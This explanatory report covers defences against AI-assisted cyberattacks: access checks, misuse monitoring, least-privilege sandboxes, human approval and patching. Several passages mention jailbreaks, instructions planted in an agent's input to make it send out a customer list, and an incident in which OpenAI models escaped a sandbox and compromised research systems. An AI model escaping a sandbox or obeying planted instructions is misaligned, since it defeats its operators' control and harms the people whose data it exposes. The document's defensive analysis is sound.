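Outside critics disagree about whether these programmes need more rules or fewer. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* objects that each company chooses its own criteria for admitting and suspending users, without independent oversight. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes broad legal requirements to check customers' identities. It argues that regulators would struggle to separate risky security work from routine work, and that some companies would avoid security work altogether to escape scrutiny. The institute wants governments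 to try tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and support for ordinary security first.

The Cato Institute accepts that identity checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems, so its criticism applies less to Glasswing or Daybreak Red. Both objections apply only to attackers who need a provider's permission. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

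### Watching what users do

Once an attacker has an account, the provider can look for patterns of misuse across many requests. The Forum gives the example of a user who sends many questions in an hour about increasingly specific ways to attack a system. Automated systems can spot such patterns but still miss many attacks, and human review is slow and hard to scale.

This kind of analysis requires records. Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which lets it study jailbreaks and fix the weaknesses they reveal, but it says the policy has "real costs" with customers. The time limit protects privacy but can also help patient attackers. If someone uses the model to survey a network and waits six weeks before breaking in, the record of the survey may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

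Closing an attacker's account stops only what they haven't yet done. GTG-1002 had broken into several networks before monitoring detected it, and one ShinyHunters associate took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning the associate the next morning would have been too late to protect that company, though it could have prevented an attack on another.

An attacker banned by one provider can move to another, so companies benefit from warning each other. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what competition and export control laws allow them to share.

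The agreement also leaves out some important developers. In June, the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four leading models FAR.AI compared, or the Chinese companies that develop the strongest open-weight models.

Monitoring may also slow the improvement of open-weight models by detecting distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. This can transfer abilities without the safeguards. A provider can look for and close accounts that collect answers on a large scale, but it cannot undo training that has already happened. Meserole argues that protecting American infrastructure will fail unless companies and governments also deal with unauthorised distillation. The Forum's members also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their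 models.

Most of the people who lose privacy have done nothing wrong. A security tester's conversations may include a client's code, passwords and unfixed flaws. Storing them for a month gives the provider evidence of misuse but also creates a valuable target for thieves. The Cato Institute worries that a provider might have to ask each business how many accounts it wants, what share of them will do security work and what that work involves, and then keep its logs. Some companies will accept this to get a better model, but others may run an open-weight model privately, where the provider can't monitor them.

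### Limits on the agent

A company can restrict what its agent does even if the model has been jailbroken or hijacked. For example, the shop owner's agent needs to read the order files and change the import program, but not to open the customer list or send email. Giving an agent only the access its task requires is called least privilege.

The owner can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer with restricted access to files and networks. The owner can also give the agent short-lived credentials, which a thief cannot keep using for weeks. Finally, the owner can require a person's approval before the agent deletes data, pays a bill or does anything else that would be hard to undo.

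These controls can be more predictable than guardrails. A model that refuses nine times to send the customer list may send it the tenth time, but it can't send a file that the harness has no permission to open. Meserole also distinguishes firm limits on the agent's surroundings and tools from the model and harness, which fail in ways that are hard to predict. In his testimony, he gives reasons for using such limits but doesn't measure how much harm they prevent.

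He pays particular attention to agents that can read private data, receive material from strangers and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities would stop planted instructions from making the agent send out the customer list. But an agent that deals with customers may need all three, and each restriction makes it less useful.

The limits can also fail. A sandbox is software, so it can have flaws. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's escaped models compromised parts of the company's own research systems too, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

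A later OpenAI test showed that some of these barriers may be weak. In October, its agents wrote 948 working attacks that could give an ordinary user full control of a Linux computer. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that the work cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per attack. OpenAI concluded that a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on an out-of-date system should count as having full control. A sandbox that relies only on a limited user account may therefore offer little protection unless its owner installs updates quickly.

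How much short-lived credentials limit the damage depends on how soon they expire. The ShinyHunters associate who used one victim's API key for about three weeks would have lost access much sooner if the key had expired after a day. But a one-day limit would not have stopped the three-hour takeover.

Human approval works only if someone reads the request and understands it. An automatic reply, like the one Astra received in AISI's simulations, offers no protection. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may start approving them almost automatically. Reserving approval for a few risky actions makes careful review more likely, although a series of small steps may still cause harm.

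None of these measures restrains someone who uses an agent to attack others. The attacker owns the machine, chooses the agent's permissions and can switch off the sandbox. The person who approved GTG-1002's break-ins was one of the attackers. A provider can impose some limits if the agent's tools run on the provider's servers, but the attacker can usually connect the model to a private machine instead.

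The same measures can still protect the target. If a hospital receptionist's account can open only the day's appointments, an intruder who steals its password can at first open only those. This applies whether the intruder is a person or an agent, and whichever model the agent uses.

### Repairing the targets

Patching, or installing repairs for known flaws, is a basic defence, but organisations now have less time to do it. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues write in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026) that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious attacks were "months away" from being widely available, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*.

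Defenders also have more flaws to repair. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The number of high-risk flaws rose from 131 to more than 350. Some of this increase is good news, because defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, but it can overwhelm an organisation whose staff has not grown. Suppose one disclosed flaw in a hundred affects a hospital, and its staff can repair 80 a month. They could have handled January's 50 or so, but at August's rate of about 107, they would fall behind by another 27 every month.

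AI can help fix software flaws as well as find them, but fixing them is taking longer. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, founded with the security company Trail of Bits, searches open-source software for flaws. SecurityWeek reports that human experts check the findings, remove duplicates and develop patches before contacting the volunteers and small teams who maintain the software. The programme's public count on 25 October was as follows.

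| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found in 68 projects | 1,995 | 100% |
| Patches written | 679 | 34% |
| Patches accepted by the projects | 466 | 23% |

Exame points out that a finding may not be a serious flaw, and that users may not have installed a patch the project has accepted. The programme was also still growing when the figures were taken, so some of the 1,316 findings without a patch may have been only days old. Even so, the figures suggest that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them.

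Patches can cause new problems. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had accepted and found 21 regressions, cases where something that used to work had stopped working or got worse. Sixteen affected what a program did, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. None weakened a security protection, according to the company, which was assessing its own work. A hospital still has a good reason to test a patch before installing it on equipment patients depend on, even though waiting gives attackers more time.

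The quality of AI findings seems high when experts check them. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that, in a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. This is better evidence of protection than a count of discoveries, although it concerns only one product.

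Developers also have to decide whom to tell about a flaw before a repair is ready. OpenAI proposed a five-stage process after a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), the software's maintainers would first confirm the flaw and test a repair with the help of leading models. They would then give some affected organisations a head start, bring in governments, and widen the group once the plans were settled. After releasing the repair, they would publish guidance and help others install it.

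Early notice lets a web hosting company prepare a defence before attackers know about the flaw, but every additional recipient could leak it. Secrecy also can't prevent someone else from finding the same flaw. Another company had found one of the two PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found both. An attacker with a similar model might have found them too.

OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should use a security flaw to repair machines they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This could protect abandoned equipment, but it would mean breaking into a system to fix it, and a faulty repair could shut down something important.

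### What industry proposes and what critics want first

OpenAI's October blueprint combines many of these measures. It calls on governments to require model developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and ordinary users to secure the systems they control. It also calls on governments to help modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders may have an advantage before strong offensive abilities become widely available.

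Requirements for hosting companies could make it harder for people who rent an open-weight model to escape monitoring by switching hosts. But criminals who run a model on their own machines are unlikely to obey a rule about securing it, so the blueprint's main protection against them is to defend their targets better.

OpenAI sells AI for cyber defence, and independent specialists have questioned whether it should come first. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, University of Melbourne researcher Murray supports using AI but argues that organisations should first find out what systems they have, which ones attackers can reach and how quickly they can install security fixes. Otherwise, Murray argues, they are using AI to defend systems that are still easy to break into.

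A critic quoted in CPO Magazine made a similar objection to *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an industry letter that OpenAI organised in August. The critic wants governments to pay for taking industrial control equipment off the public internet, securing remote access, dividing up networks and keeping backups before they spend public money on AI defences. Many of the companies that signed the letter sell security products.

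Both critics wrote before the blueprint came out, and it also mentions insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to pay for first. The critics have a strong case where money is short, because basic measures can work even against flaws nobody has discovered yet. Dividing a network into sections can stop an intruder in the hospital's booking system from reaching its medical equipment, and backups can let the hospital recover from a ransomware attack without paying the ransom.

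Small operators need this help most. Meserole expects attackers to take more interest in poorly defended water, energy and healthcare organisations, which were not always worth a skilled person's time before AI reduced the work. Raieste and colleagues don't expect to prevent every successful attack, so they recommend that countries decide in advance which services must not fail, to keep an attack from becoming a national crisis.

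### Which attackers each measure stops

The ratings in this table are based on judgement rather than measurement. The first three columns assume that the attacker uses a closed model, and the last column covers anyone who runs an open-weight model privately.

| Measure | Novice | Criminal group | State | Private open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and trusted access | Usually keep specialised models out of reach | Slow the group down until it steals or buys an account | Weak against insiders and convincing false identities | No effect |
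| Monitoring, bans and information sharing | Often effective, but may come after some harm | Shorten campaigns, but the group can replace accounts | May expose long campaigns, but a state can spread out its work | No effect |
| Limits on a company's own agents | Reduce the damage from simple hijacking | Reduce the damage, unless the group escapes the sandbox | Useful, but a state may have unknown flaws to exploit | Protect the company's agents but do not restrain the attacker's |
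| Fast patching | Stops many attacks that use known flaws | Stops many attacks, if repairs arrive before the group does | Little help against unknown flaws | Works equally well |
| Divided networks, restricted accounts and backups | Often stop or contain the attack | Limit how far the group gets and speed up recovery | Can slow and contain the attack, but may not stop it | Work equally well |
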